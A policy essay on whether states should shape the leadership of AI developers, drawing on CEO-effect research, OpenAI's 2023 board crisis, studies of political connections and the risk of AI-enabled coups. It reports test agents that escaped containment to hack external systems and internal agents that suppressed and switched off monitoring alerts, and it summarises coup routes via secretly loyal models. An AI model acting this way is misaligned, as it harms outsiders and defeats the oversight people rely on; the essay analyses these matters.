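A developer has to find out how well a model can hack, and it can't fully do so with every safeguard switched on. But Brockman's point supports testing under tight control, and OpenAI controlled these tests less tightly than its public products. Even if such testing makes everyone safer on balance, the policy harmed outsiders who had no say in it. The harm in July was limited, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects other organisations' models to reach similar capabilities soon.

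### How much chief executives change what companies do

Executives who change employers provide some of the best evidence that leaders matter. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tracked just over 500 top managers at about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies. If a manager buys many businesses at one company and then does the same at the next, the habit probably belongs to the manager. Bertrand and Schoar controlled for lasting differences between companies to avoid attributing a company's long-standing practices to its manager.

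Statistical models explained, on average, over four percentage points more of the variation in company policy when they accounted for who the managers were. The managers' identity mattered most for acquisitions, diversification, dividends, cost-cutting and how comfortably a company could pay the interest on its debts. None of these is a safety decision, but a chief executive can order a delay or a larger security budget about as directly as an acquisition.

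The result does not show why managers differ. An executive may impose a personal style on a company, or a board that already wants to expand may hire someone known for expanding. Bertrand and Schoar do not try to settle which is more common. If a board chose its chief executive for a willingness to take risks, and the state removed that person, the board would probably appoint someone similar.

Researchers disagree much more about profits. The "CEO effect" is the share of the variation in companies' performance associated with who is in charge, after accounting for other influences such as industry and year. Quigley and Graffin (2016) report in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* that earlier estimates were most often near 15%. Fitza (2014) argued in *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects* that such estimates mix chief executives'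 influence with luck. His data covered the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012, according to Carrier Management (2015).

Suppose that results at a thousand identical companies vary from year to year purely by chance, and that each company changes its chief executive every four years. Some chief executives will have better luck than others during their terms. The variance of a four-year average is a quarter of the variance of a single year's result, so a simple calculation would attribute about 25% of all the variation to chief executives, even though they had made no difference. With ten-year terms, the figure would fall to 10% because good and bad luck would have longer to cancel out.

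According to Fierce Healthcare's *The 'CEO effect' overblown, researcher says*, Fitza attributes more than 70% of the apparent effect to luck. If chief executives appear to explain 15% of the variation in performance, they would then actually explain less than 4.5%. Quigley and Graffin replied that his method substantially overstates chance. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter*, answered that more advanced statistical methods do not avoid the problem. Quigley et al. (2021) later reviewed the debate and sided with those who find a meaningfully large effect, though Quigley was a party to the dispute. Quigley and Graffin also concede that all this research rests on association and does not necessarily show causation.

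Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle analysed 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other senior managers from 2004 to 2017, and found that the other managers had an important effect on performance, though a smaller one than chief executives did. A state that replaced only the chief executive would leave most of a developer's management in place.

Luck affects a company's profits much more than it affects whether staff carry out a chief executive's orders. If a chief executive tells staff to postpone a release, it will be postponed whatever the economy does next. The low estimates are therefore weak evidence that leaders have no influence over safety. They do show that nobody, including a government, can judge a leader well from a few years of results.

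### Whether competition makes leaders interchangeable

Bertrand and Schoar note that economists have often assumed managers are perfect substitutes for one another. The assumption seems plausible for AI developers. A chief executive who held back a model for safety would lose customers and staff to competitors, and investors would then press for a replacement who would release models sooner.

Events in 2026 partly support this view. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. An OpenAI spokesman complained that California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major developer had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Three companies with very different leaders had similar failures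 within months of each other, which suggests that shared pressures, or shared ignorance of how to contain such models, mattered more than the leaders' character.

Yet the same leaders have sometimes made costly decisions that competition did not force on them. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though the department said other suppliers would be more accommodating. OpenAI's pause delayed its most advanced research at what it called significant cost, and Altman put off the company's stock-market listing until 2027 to concentrate on safety. But OpenAI acted only after an embarrassing attack, when senators and state prosecutors were already asking questions, so its pause is stronger evidence that leaders can slow down than that they will do so without such pressure.

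Competition probably narrows a leader's options but still leaves some choice. Suppose a cautious chief executive wants to delay a dangerous model by six months but can delay it only one month before customers leave. Replacing a reckless leader with her would gain one month, while a rule that bound every developer could gain all six. The more competition constrains leaders, the more a government should prefer industry-wide rules to changing the leadership of one company.

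### The firing and return of Sam Altman in 2023

States have a reason to intervene if a company's board cannot remove a dangerous chief executive. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he was reinstated within days. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI then had six directors, including Altman and Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. They gave the public no examples.

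Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the announcement. It soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

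Within five days, Altman agreed to return as chief executive. Sutskever and two other directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should start building effective regulation. They did not ask governments to choose OpenAI's next chief executive. Both had lost the dispute they were describing, so they had an interest in blaming the system. But they had also held the formal power that was supposed to make OpenAI different from an ordinary company, and few people were better placed to judge how effective that power was.

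Altman's defenders can answer that his reinstatement was a check that corrected the board's mistake. The directors explained their decision badly and had not prepared for the reaction. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the dispute had not arisen from concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner later said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

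Outsiders still cannot tell who was right about Altman, but the argument does not depend on it. Employees and Microsoft could have reversed a well-founded dismissal in the same way. They prevailed because OpenAI could not operate without them, though few of them had seen the directors' reasons.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, published a few weeks after Altman's return, that companies with a social mission tend to drift towards profit even when their legal structure gives control to people with no financial stake. A developer needs enormous amounts of capital and a small number of highly paid researchers. Investors expect a return, and much of the researchers' wealth is in shares, so both groups push independent directors towards profit.

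Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the drift is not inevitable, but in that case the company's own leaders were willing to lose the money. Anthropic's trustees have not yet shown that they could overrule a chief executive who wanted to go faster and had the staff's support, and neither has the OpenAI Foundation under its new rules.

The evidence therefore suggests that internal checks may work, but that outsiders cannot count on them when the chief executive is popular and the company is making its employees rich. Officials can weaken the checks further, as the White House probably did when Nvidia's directors reversed their decision on Jensen Huang.

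### The White House Accord, audits and outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls over their work, have an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The agreement is voluntary. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Trump called it "morally binding", and that Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied at a Senate hearing the next day that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound.

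Illinois has made outside audits a legal duty, so the developers its law covers cannot withdraw because they dislike an auditor's questions. But an audit can only compare a company with a standard, and the standard may not cover the danger. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated test environment before July, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. An auditor who visited in June might have confirmed that the environment had passed its tests. Under a better standard, the auditor would also have checked whether the monitors that read the models' reasoning were running on every internal evaluation, and would have found that they were not.

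Evaluators who work inside a company can notice such gaps sooner than an occasional auditor. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Infobae, OpenAI has since brought in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. But these researchers depend on the company for access, and a promise to admit evaluators does not give them authority to stop a test or a release.

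Access alone may also not be enough. The Decoder reports that METR estimates fully investigating a serious incident could take weeks or months, because investigators need to establish which training led to the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate hearing that agents now do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail in many cases. Companies instead use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. According to the Associated Press's account of the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that some agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

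Lawsuits give the state more force, but they come after the harm. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the Foundation and one by the company, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, and either could cost the company much more than the penalties.

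### Whether to try better rules first

These gaps show that current rules are weak, but stronger ones might work, and American legislators have barely tried them. Hawley wants developers to pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Congress could also require monitoring of internal tests and immediate reports of escaped agents, and give outside evaluators a legal right of entry and the power to halt a test. These measures would bind every developer without giving officials a say in who runs the companies.

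One argument for state influence over leaders is that there may be no time to try rules on conduct first. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Fixing rules after they fail is a poor plan if the first failure is irreversible. But urgency is also a reason to prefer rules on conduct, because action against a leader can be slow. Britain's case against the banker Jes Staley took more than five years, while a legislature could require monitoring in every internal test from a fixed date. A new chief executive who took over OpenAI in June 2026 would also have inherited the flaws in its test environment.

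The better answer is that rules on conduct depend on leaders' honesty. Every such rule relies on information that the company holds, and its leaders decide how much of it to release. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's account is right, a stricter duty to report incidents would not have helped him much, because the company would have controlled what went into the reports. A fine on the company would also not remove an executive who had decided to hide something.

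Congress could reasonably add a personal sanction for deceiving regulators without waiting for other rules to fail, since those rules would work badly without it. When a leader is honest but takes more risk than officials would like, legislators should first write down how much risk they will allow, then enforce that limit against everyone.

### Enacted law and officials' wishes

The state has some advantages over anyone else who might restrain a developer's leaders. It can compel people to hand over documents and testify. It can bind all the companies in a market, so that a careful company does not lose business to a careless one. It also represents people who neither own shares in a developer nor work for one, and whom investors and employees have no duty to protect.

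A government does not represent everyone at risk from AI, but its rules can still protect people abroad. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. An American regulator might care less about Australians than about Americans, but OpenAI's shareholders have no duty to care about Australians at all, and a rule that made OpenAI contain its agents would protect people in both countries.

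Even if the state is the right body to act, that does not mean any official may act for it. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a system of rules counts as law only if its rules are general, public, clear and possible to obey, they apply to future conduct, and officials follow them in practice. A statute that bars executives who lie to safety regulators can meet these conditions, but a president's phone call about a particular chief executive cannot, because it concerns one person and neither the public nor other companies can learn what standard the president applied.

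Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how enacted law can reach an individual leader. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) announced the case on 1 June. The suit names Altman personally and accuses him and the company of putting speed to market above users' safety and ignoring repeated warnings from experts. The attorney general is an elected politician and may have political reasons to sue a famous executive, but he has to rely on a state law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, Altman can answer the charges, and a court will decide the case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by contrast, came back "at Trump's insistence", according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026). No statute sets a standard that he could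 be said to have met or failed.

Congress has passed no law that lets a president select a chip maker's chief executive. A supporter of the president might reply that voters chose Trump but not Nvidia's directors, but they chose him to carry out the laws. If voters want presidents to have that power, their representatives can create it after openly debating its limits.

### Which means of influence the argument supports

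If every premise holds, the argument supports a fitness test under which a court could remove the leader of any large developer for proven deception about safety. The test would address the danger of concealment, which rules on conduct leave unaddressed. Under this test, the facts OpenAI has published about the attack on Hugging Face would not have justified removing anyone, because they show poor safeguards and missed warnings but no lie by a particular leader.

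The weakness of internal checks also justifies laws about who chooses a developer's leaders. Delaware's limit on the overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a modest example. A legislature could go further and require large developers to keep some directors with no financial stake, let those directors speak to safety staff without the chief executive present, and forbid the company to punish the directors for reporting to a regulator. Employees and investors could still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023, but the directors could show their evidence to a regulator.

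The case for appointing leaders is much weaker than the case for removing them. A judge can establish whether an executive deleted the record of an incident. To choose a better successor, an official would have to predict how someone will behave in a job few people have ever held. Even researchers with data on 1,500 companies could not agree on how much of past performance was luck. Once a court has removed a leader, the board should therefore choose the next one.

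The five premises do not support threats over contracts, promises of lenient enforcement or private demands for a resignation, because these all rest on what an official wants, and under the last premise only law has authority. They also do not justify buying control of a developer, because the state can pass and enforce laws against dangerous conduct without owning shares.

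## The case against state influence over leaders

Even a fitness test that a court applies gives the state some say over who may lead an AI developer. Opponents argue that owners have a right to choose their company's leaders, that officials will reward friends and punish critics, and that directors cannot serve both their shareholders and the president. They also warn that political influence makes companies less productive and could help a small group seize power. Only a strict version of the owners' right would rule out every kind of state influence over selection. The economic objection applies to any measure that does more harm than it prevents. Favouritism, divided loyalties and the danger of a power grab are mainly reasons to oppose giving officials discretionary power.

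### The owners' right to choose

A company's owners have normally built it or paid for it, and the right to decide who runs it is a large part of what they own. A state that imposes a chief executive takes that right away from them, even if their shares keep their value. It also interferes with the founders, investors and employees who chose to work together under a particular leader. On this view, imposing a leader is wrong even if the state's candidate would do the job better.

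The Cato Institute applies this reasoning to Nvidia. Two shareholders urged the directors to keep an open mind about Jensen Huang's return, and employees were among those who petitioned for it. Cato says shareholders and employees had every right to make their case to the board, but asks why it was the president's place to make the deal.

Many investors in AI developers have already given up the choice of leaders. People who buy Anthropic's shares, for example, accept that a trust and the co-founders will choose the directors. This doesn't weaken the objection to state influence, because a state that overrode the arrangement would break terms that everyone involved had agreed to.

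The objection is stronger as a moral argument than as a legal one. In *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984), the US Supreme Court let Minnesota require a club for young businessmen to admit women as full members. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that the Constitution strongly protects groups that exist mainly to express views, but gives commercial associations only minimal protection. A developer makes its money by selling a product, even if it claims that its safety mission makes it more than a business.

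States already limit owners' choice of leaders in banking and defence, where regulators can ban a dishonest banker and a contractor's chief executive needs a security clearance. A defender of owners' rights can answer that banks accepted these limits in return for government deposit insurance, and defence contractors accepted them in return for government work. A developer that sells only to private customers has not made that kind of agreement.

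Nuclear regulation is a better precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can bar people who deliberately break its rules from work it licenses. This power covers presidents as well as technicians, including at small private companies that use radioactive material to inspect welds. These companies need no public money or government contracts. The commission regulates them because they could injure people who never agreed to the risk, which is also the main reason for regulating AI developers.

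How much choice a measure takes from owners also matters. If a court disqualifies one of a board's 20 acceptable candidates for lying to safety inspectors, the board can still choose from 19, whereas it has no choice if the state appoints the chief executive. Someone who thinks the owners' right to choose leaders is important but not absolute can therefore accept disqualification for proven misconduct and reject state appointment. Someone who thinks the right is absolute has to reject both, along with the existing bans on dishonest bankers, which few people would want to abolish.

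### Favouritism and retaliation

Cato's main argument is that once the president has made his wishes known, a director who still thinks rehiring Huang is a mistake has to consider what Nvidia might lose by defying the president, as well as how Huang compares with the other candidates. The administration controls Nvidia's exports to China and already claims a share of some of its revenue there.

Suppose the director expects Huang's return to leave Nvidia $5 billion worse off than hiring someone else would. The director also sees a 10% chance that refusing the president will cost the company $100 billion in lost export licences. The expected cost of refusing is $10 billion, so a director who cares only about the company will vote for Huang. The president doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the director already knows the licences are at risk.

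The pressure continues after the vote. Nvidia's own investigation is still open, and Cato doubts that the directors would act on damaging findings about a chief executive whom Trump has declared essential to American prosperity. Huang is also in a weaker position because Trump helped him get his job back and can remind him of that when asking for a favour.

Cato opposes this kind of intervention on principle. It explains how the pressure could have worked but doesn't show that any director gave in to it. The directors' unanimous vote is equally consistent with fear and with persuasion. But that uncertainty itself harms shareholders, who can no longer tell whether the board chose Huang on his merits.

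Trump's preferences also changed quickly. Cato notes that on 12 November he said there was "only one man" to replace Huang, meaning Apple's former chief executive Tim Cook. Eleven days later he took credit for bringing Huang back. Without a published standard to follow, a board that wants to satisfy a president has to keep asking him what he wants. It therefore has a reason to choose a chief executive who gets on well with him and to avoid anyone who has criticised him. Other executives can see how the Pentagon treated Anthropic after Dario Amodei refused its terms in public. After a few such episodes, boards may select loyal leaders even if no official asks them to.

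Favouritism towards one company can weaken the laws that apply to all. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang owes his Nvidia comeback to Trump* points out that American export controls on chips depend on other countries' cooperation. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales by their own companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron, largely because the United States argued that security should come before profit. Their politicians may find those restrictions harder to defend if Washington exempts a favoured chief executive from its own procedures. The article says that American credibility has already suffered severely, but it gives no example of an ally relaxing its controls, so the idea that allies will do so is still a prediction.

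The best reply is that officials can abuse almost any power over business, including tax audits and competition law, yet hardly anyone concludes that states should give up those powers. Legislators instead limit the grounds on which officials can act and let courts check the facts.

Even if a judge decides whether an executive is fit to lead, officials still choose whom to investigate. Suppose ten executives have concealed similar incidents, and the agency brings cases against only the two who criticised the president. Both cases are sound on their facts, but the agency has used them to punish criticism. Defendants can rarely prove this. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants who claimed selective prosecution to produce evidence that officials had spared others in the same position, and the government usually holds that evidence. Congress could require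 the agency to report to a court every complaint it receives, with its reasons for closing each one. Such rules can greatly reduce favouritism but can't end it, because an investigation alone can damage an innocent executive for years.

### Directors between their shareholders and the state

When an official privately presses a board to hire or dismiss someone, the directors keep all the legal responsibility for a decision over which the official has much of the power. Shareholders usually cannot sue the official, who owes them no duty, and *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) protects presidents from claims for damages over their official acts.

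Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, someone whose instructions a company's directors habitually follow counts as a "shadow director" and can owe the company a director's duties. But the Act exempts advice that government ministers give as ministers, so a minister can guide a board for years without taking on a director's legal responsibilities.

Directors may hope that an official's assurance will at least protect them from their shareholders. Nvidia's directors cited the vice president's assurance when they rehired Huang. In Delaware, where Nvidia is incorporated, section 141(e) of the corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's staff, or on outside experts selected with reasonable care by the company or on its behalf. Nvidia's board did not select the vice president, and a politician who wants a particular outcome is not an independent expert on whether it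 is safe.

An official's assurance also covers only what the official knows and is willing to vouch for. The Straits Times reports that the FBI's inquiry into Alice Huang had reached no conclusions when the board voted, and calls the officials' assurances a substitute for a legal finding. Directors who know that investigators are still working can hardly claim later that they thought the matter was closed. They also still have to decide whether a chief executive has been honest with them, and no official can do that for them.

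A promise of lenient enforcement protects directors even less, because it does not make an illegal sale legal. In a 2011 case about the mining company Massey Energy, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", so directors may not knowingly let a company break the law even if it is profitable. Prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring charges for export control violations. The administration that takes office in January 2029 could therefore prosecute sales made in 2025, and courts very rarely hold the government to an official's informal promise.

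A regulator's approval may not protect a company's directors from shareholder lawsuits. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders accused Boeing's directors of having no proper system for monitoring safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the main claim proceed, reasoning that the aircraft's compliance with regulations did not prove that the board had met its own duty to oversee safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. An AI developer's directors might face a similar claim if they relied on an official's assurance that the chief executive was honest and had no way to check what the chief executive told them about dangerous models.

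In practice, directors seldom pay damages themselves. Insurers paid the Boeing settlement, for example. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, so shareholders generally have to prove disloyalty or bad faith. A board that meets several times, takes legal advice and records its reasons will usually be safe whether it yields to the president or refuses. Fear of shareholders therefore explains little of why a board yields, and directors are more likely to fear what the state can do to the company.

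The objection is much weaker against a court order. When a judge bars an executive, the directors breach no duty by obeying, and anyone can read in the judgment who made the decision and why. A written veto under a golden share also leaves a record, but the official who uses it owes no duty to the other shareholders.

### The economic cost of political influence

Critics also expect state influence to make companies less productive. JoAnne Feeney, a portfolio manager quoted by Cato, says investors now have to consider the president's influence on different companies when they decide which shares to hold. Money may then go to the companies with the best political prospects rather than the best products.

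*Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) sets out the standard theory. The paper argues that politicians often know a state company is wasteful but want the waste because it wins support. For example, American public agencies that provide municipal services typically employ 20% to 30% more people than private contractors do for the same output. Shleifer and Vishny reject the idea that governments run companies to correct market failures.

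In their model, a politician wants a company to employ people it doesn't need. He can offer the manager a subsidy, and the manager can offer him a bribe. Suppose 100 unneeded workers would cost a private company $10 million a year, and their support is worth $6 million to the politician. If the manager controls hiring, the politician would have to provide a $10 million subsidy to get jobs he values at only $6 million, so he doesn't. If the politician controls hiring, he can demand the jobs, but the manager would gain by paying him $8 million to drop the demand. The company hires no unneeded workers in either case, and control over hiring affects only whether the manager pays a bribe.

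Shareholders own a fraction α of the company, and the Treasury owns the rest. The company receives a subsidy t, employs L unneeded workers at a wage w, and pays a bribe b. The shareholders gain α(t − wL) − b. The politician gains B(L) − C(T) + b, where B(L) is the political value of the jobs and C(T) is the political cost of T, the Treasury's net spending. Because the Treasury shares in the company's gains and losses, T = αt + (1 − α)wL. The two gains therefore add up to B(L) − C(T) + T − wL, which contains neither b nor α. If the politician and the manager can pay each other freely, they will choose the jobs and subsidy that maximize this total, whoever owns the company.

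Control matters once bribes are impossible. In the example, a politician who controls hiring adds jobs worth $6 million to him at a cost of $10 million to the company, while a manager who controls hiring still refuses to add them. Ownership also matters if voters will not tolerate subsidies to profitable companies, a limit that Shleifer and Vishny call a "decency" constraint. A profitable private company is then hard to influence, because the politician can openly give it little.

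An official might want an AI developer to build a data centre in a particular state, or to stay silent about risks. In return, the official could offer an export licence or drop an investigation instead of giving a subsidy. These favours use no visible public money, so public disapproval would probably restrain them less than it restrains subsidies. Private ownership would then give a developer's leaders little protection against political bargaining. Rules would protect them better, because an official who must grant a licence to every company that meets published conditions cannot offer one as a favour.

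The model shows what follows if politicians seek support from interest groups, but that motive is assumed, not proven. An official might press a developer to hire more safety staff, which would look like waste in the company's accounts but could protect the public.

### What studies of political connections have found

The best-known measurement of political favour comes from Indonesia under President Suharto. *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman, 2001) examines six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about Suharto's health reached the Jakarta stock exchange. A consulting firm had rated the country's largest business groups from one to five by how much their profits depended on political connections, and Fisman compared the share prices of 79 companies in those groups. If investors valued Suharto's favour, bad news about his health should have hurt the share prices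 of the most dependent companies most.

Shares in the more dependent companies fell further in all six episodes. For each additional 1% that the whole market fell in response to a rumour, each step up the five-point scale went with a further fall of about 0.28 percentage points. Investment bankers in Jakarta most often told Fisman that the market would have dropped by 20% if Suharto had died suddenly. On that assumption, the most dependent companies would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least dependent. Fisman cautions that this estimate extends the pattern far beyond the events he observed.

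He also checked whether the shares of dependent companies reacted more strongly to any bad news. They did not fall further than others in the week after Indonesia let its currency float in August 1997, or after sharp drops in American shares. This makes the link to Suharto convincing, but the results show only what investors thought his favour was worth, not how well he ran the economy or whether the companies were badly managed.

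Similar studies in the United States have found that political ties add much less to a company's value. Fisman describes research showing that when Senator Henry Jackson died unexpectedly, companies tied to him lost a little value and companies tied to his successor on the Armed Services Committee gained. Fisman and three colleagues later found that news about Vice President Dick Cheney's health did not affect the value of companies close to him. A possible reason is that American officials at the time had less freedom to help their friends than Suharto did. If so, political favour will become more valuable as presidents gain discretionary power over companies.

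In *The Characteristics of Politically Connected Firms* (2007), the economist Mara Faccio compared 458 politically connected companies with 15,733 others in 47 countries, using data for 1997. She counted a company as connected if a top officer, or a shareholder with at least 10% of the votes, was a member of parliament, a minister or a head of state, or had close ties to a leading politician or party.

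| Average | Connected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt as a share of capital | 28.1% | 24.2% |
| Tax as a share of profit | 29.7% | 32.7% |
| Market share | 18.0% | 9.5% |

Once Faccio allowed for factors such as size, country and industry, the difference in tax was no longer statistically significant, and connected companies' return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) was 5.38 percentage points lower than unconnected companies'. The gap in debt was about 2 points in the least corrupt country and 11 in the most corrupt. She reported the same overall pattern for debt, market share and performance in a later version, *Differences between Politically Connected and Nonconnected Firms* (2010).

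The 5-point gap in profits does not prove that connections reduce profits. Faccio thinks that many connected companies were already weak and that their connections helped them. She told Vanderbilt University (2003) that such companies often lack competent managers or operate in a very difficult economy, and may look to politicians for relief. *Politically Connected Firms* (2006) found that a company's value rose significantly when it announced a new connection. A company's size can also lead to a connection, since the owner of a large company has a better chance of entering politics. Faccio tried to allow for this by comparing politicians with long and short careers, and by using statistical methods that predict which companies will form connections, but neither approach is as convincing as Fisman's use of sudden rumours.

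Her results also give little support to the specific bargain that Shleifer and Vishny describe, because connected companies did not employ more people for their size than others did. *Do Politically Connected Firms Undermine Their Own Competitiveness?* describes a similar bargain, in which favoured companies hire extra workers to protect politicians from the effects of unemployment and get a better business climate in return. Faccio's employment figures don't rule out such bargains, because politicians may ask for different things in different countries, and her data did not include payments to politicians.

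Bailouts are a clearer example of the cost to the public. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) matched each of 450 politically connected companies with an unconnected one of similar size, usually in the same country and industry. Between 1997 and 2002, governments were significantly more likely to rescue the connected companies. Among rescued companies, the connected ones performed worse than the others at the time of the bailout and over the next two years. This suggests that governments spent some of the money on weaker companies because those companies had political connections.

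These studies show that political favour can be valuable, and that companies enjoying it are often less profitable than others. The connections they examine are friendships, family ties and shared jobs. A fair fitness test creates none of these, so the studies do not show what happens when a state removes a chief executive for misconduct. They also measure profit and debt, not whether a developer tests its models safely. Researchers could repeat Fisman's study with AI developers, but only four of the five largest are listed on a stock exchange, directly or through a parent company, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of a president's favour from everything else that moves their share prices.

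Even a fair test has drawbacks, such as lawyers' fees, slower appointments and good candidates who stay away. If these reduced the value of a $2 trillion developer by 1%, the loss would be $20 billion. The test would make up for that loss if it removed a 0.5% chance of a $4 trillion disaster, which also has an expected cost of $20 billion. Nobody can estimate either number well, but the comparison shows why lost profit alone can't settle the question.

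### How advanced AI could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove one of the oldest checks on rulers, which is that seizing a country has so far required many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, civil servants can leak a plan, and workers can strike. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a would-be ruler would need far fewer of them.

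The authors describe three ways in which this could happen:

- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader and not to the law or the institution.
- Someone could secretly train a model to serve them, so that it behaves normally until it has spread through the government or the army.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade or hack better than anyone trying to stop it.

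A head of state who could choose a developer's leaders would find each of these easier. Suppose a president wants military AI that will obey him even when his orders are illegal, and the developer's chief executive refuses. If he can dismiss her at will, he can keep replacing chief executives until one agrees. He could not remove her for refusing if the law required him to prove to a judge that she had deceived a safety regulator.

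But the same argument applies to the chief executive. She could build a secret loyalty to herself into a model that her company sells to the army, or keep the company's strongest model for her own use. Today her staff might stop her, because she needs them, just as OpenAI needed the employees who brought Sam Altman back in 2023. If AI systems did most of the company's research, it would need its employees much less, and they would lose the power to resist a dangerous leader or bring back a popular one.

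The argument depends on several uncertain steps. AI systems would have to replace people in jobs that matter to a coup, governments would have to trust them with those jobs, and the plotters would have to control the systems without anyone noticing. Rival developers, foreign governments and AI systems working for the defenders might stop the plotters. No coup of this kind has happened, so the danger can't be estimated from past cases. But a successful one could be very hard to reverse, because the people who might normally resist it would have lost much of their power to do so. That is a good reason to take precautions with few drawbacks.

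If either a president or a chief executive could attempt this, neither should have complete power over the other. Full state ownership would let the president both command the army and choose who builds its AI. Complete independence for companies would leave a chief executive with no outside check until she had committed a provable crime. The two could also work together, and a chief executive who owes the job to the president has more reason to help him than one chosen by an independent board.

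Dividing the power over a developer's leaders among an agency, a judge and the board is safer, because a plotter would need all three to cooperate. Davidson and his co-authors also call for measures that do not depend on who leads the company. Developers and governments could require AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. Lying to those auditors could be a ground for removal under a fitness test.

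Dividing power this way works only if the people who share it are independent of each other, and in China they would not be. In the United States, much of the protection would depend on whether the president obeyed the judge.

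## Distrusting a leader while opposing government coercion

Someone can think that an AI developer's chief executive is unfit for the job and still oppose government threats to make the company replace him. They object to the government having this power, even when using it would remove a bad leader, because officials would still have it after he left and could use it next against a leader who had done nothing wrong. In the same way, people may be sure that a suspect is guilty and still not want the police to be able to imprison anyone without a trial.

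Believing that one leader is unfit is a reason to give officials the power to remove leaders only if they would use it mostly against unfit ones, without too much harm to everyone else. The evidence for that has to come from how officials behave, not from facts about the leader. Officials may be right about the first person they remove and still misuse the power later.

Distrust of a leader can even be a reason to oppose coercion. A chief executive who cares more about the job than about the company is likely to give officials what they want to keep it. A threat of dismissal can therefore leave an unfit leader in place and make him more obedient to the official who threatened him. According to the Cato Institute, Trump says he told Intel's Lip-Bu Tan, "If you're smart, give the United States of America 10 percent of your company," though this doesn't prove that Tan traded shares for his job.

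Distrusting a leader and opposing government coercion conflict in an emergency. If a chief executive were about to release a model that would probably kill many people, and only a government threat could stop her, few opponents of coercion would object to the threat. They can accept this exception and still oppose coercion in general, but it would have to be narrow, and a court would have to review it soon afterwards, because officials can call almost anything an emergency.

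### Four kinds of distrust

People who distrust a leader may doubt the leader's competence, honesty or motives, or may object to how much power the leader holds. Each worry calls for a different remedy, and dismissing the leader is not always the best one.

An incompetent leader may want safe models but not know how to make them. Independent tests can show whether the models are safe, and a board can hire someone better. Officials are unlikely to choose better than the board.

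Dishonesty is a stronger reason for removal, because regulators and directors rely on what a leader tells them. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's Jensen Huang of lying repeatedly. According to the transcript published by Hendrix, she said he had denied there was evidence of chip smuggling when it was already front-page news, and had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Huang maintains that Nvidia never knowingly supplied smugglers. Inspectors could settle such a dispute by counting the chips themselves. If a court then found that a leader had lied, it could remove that leader under a fitness test.

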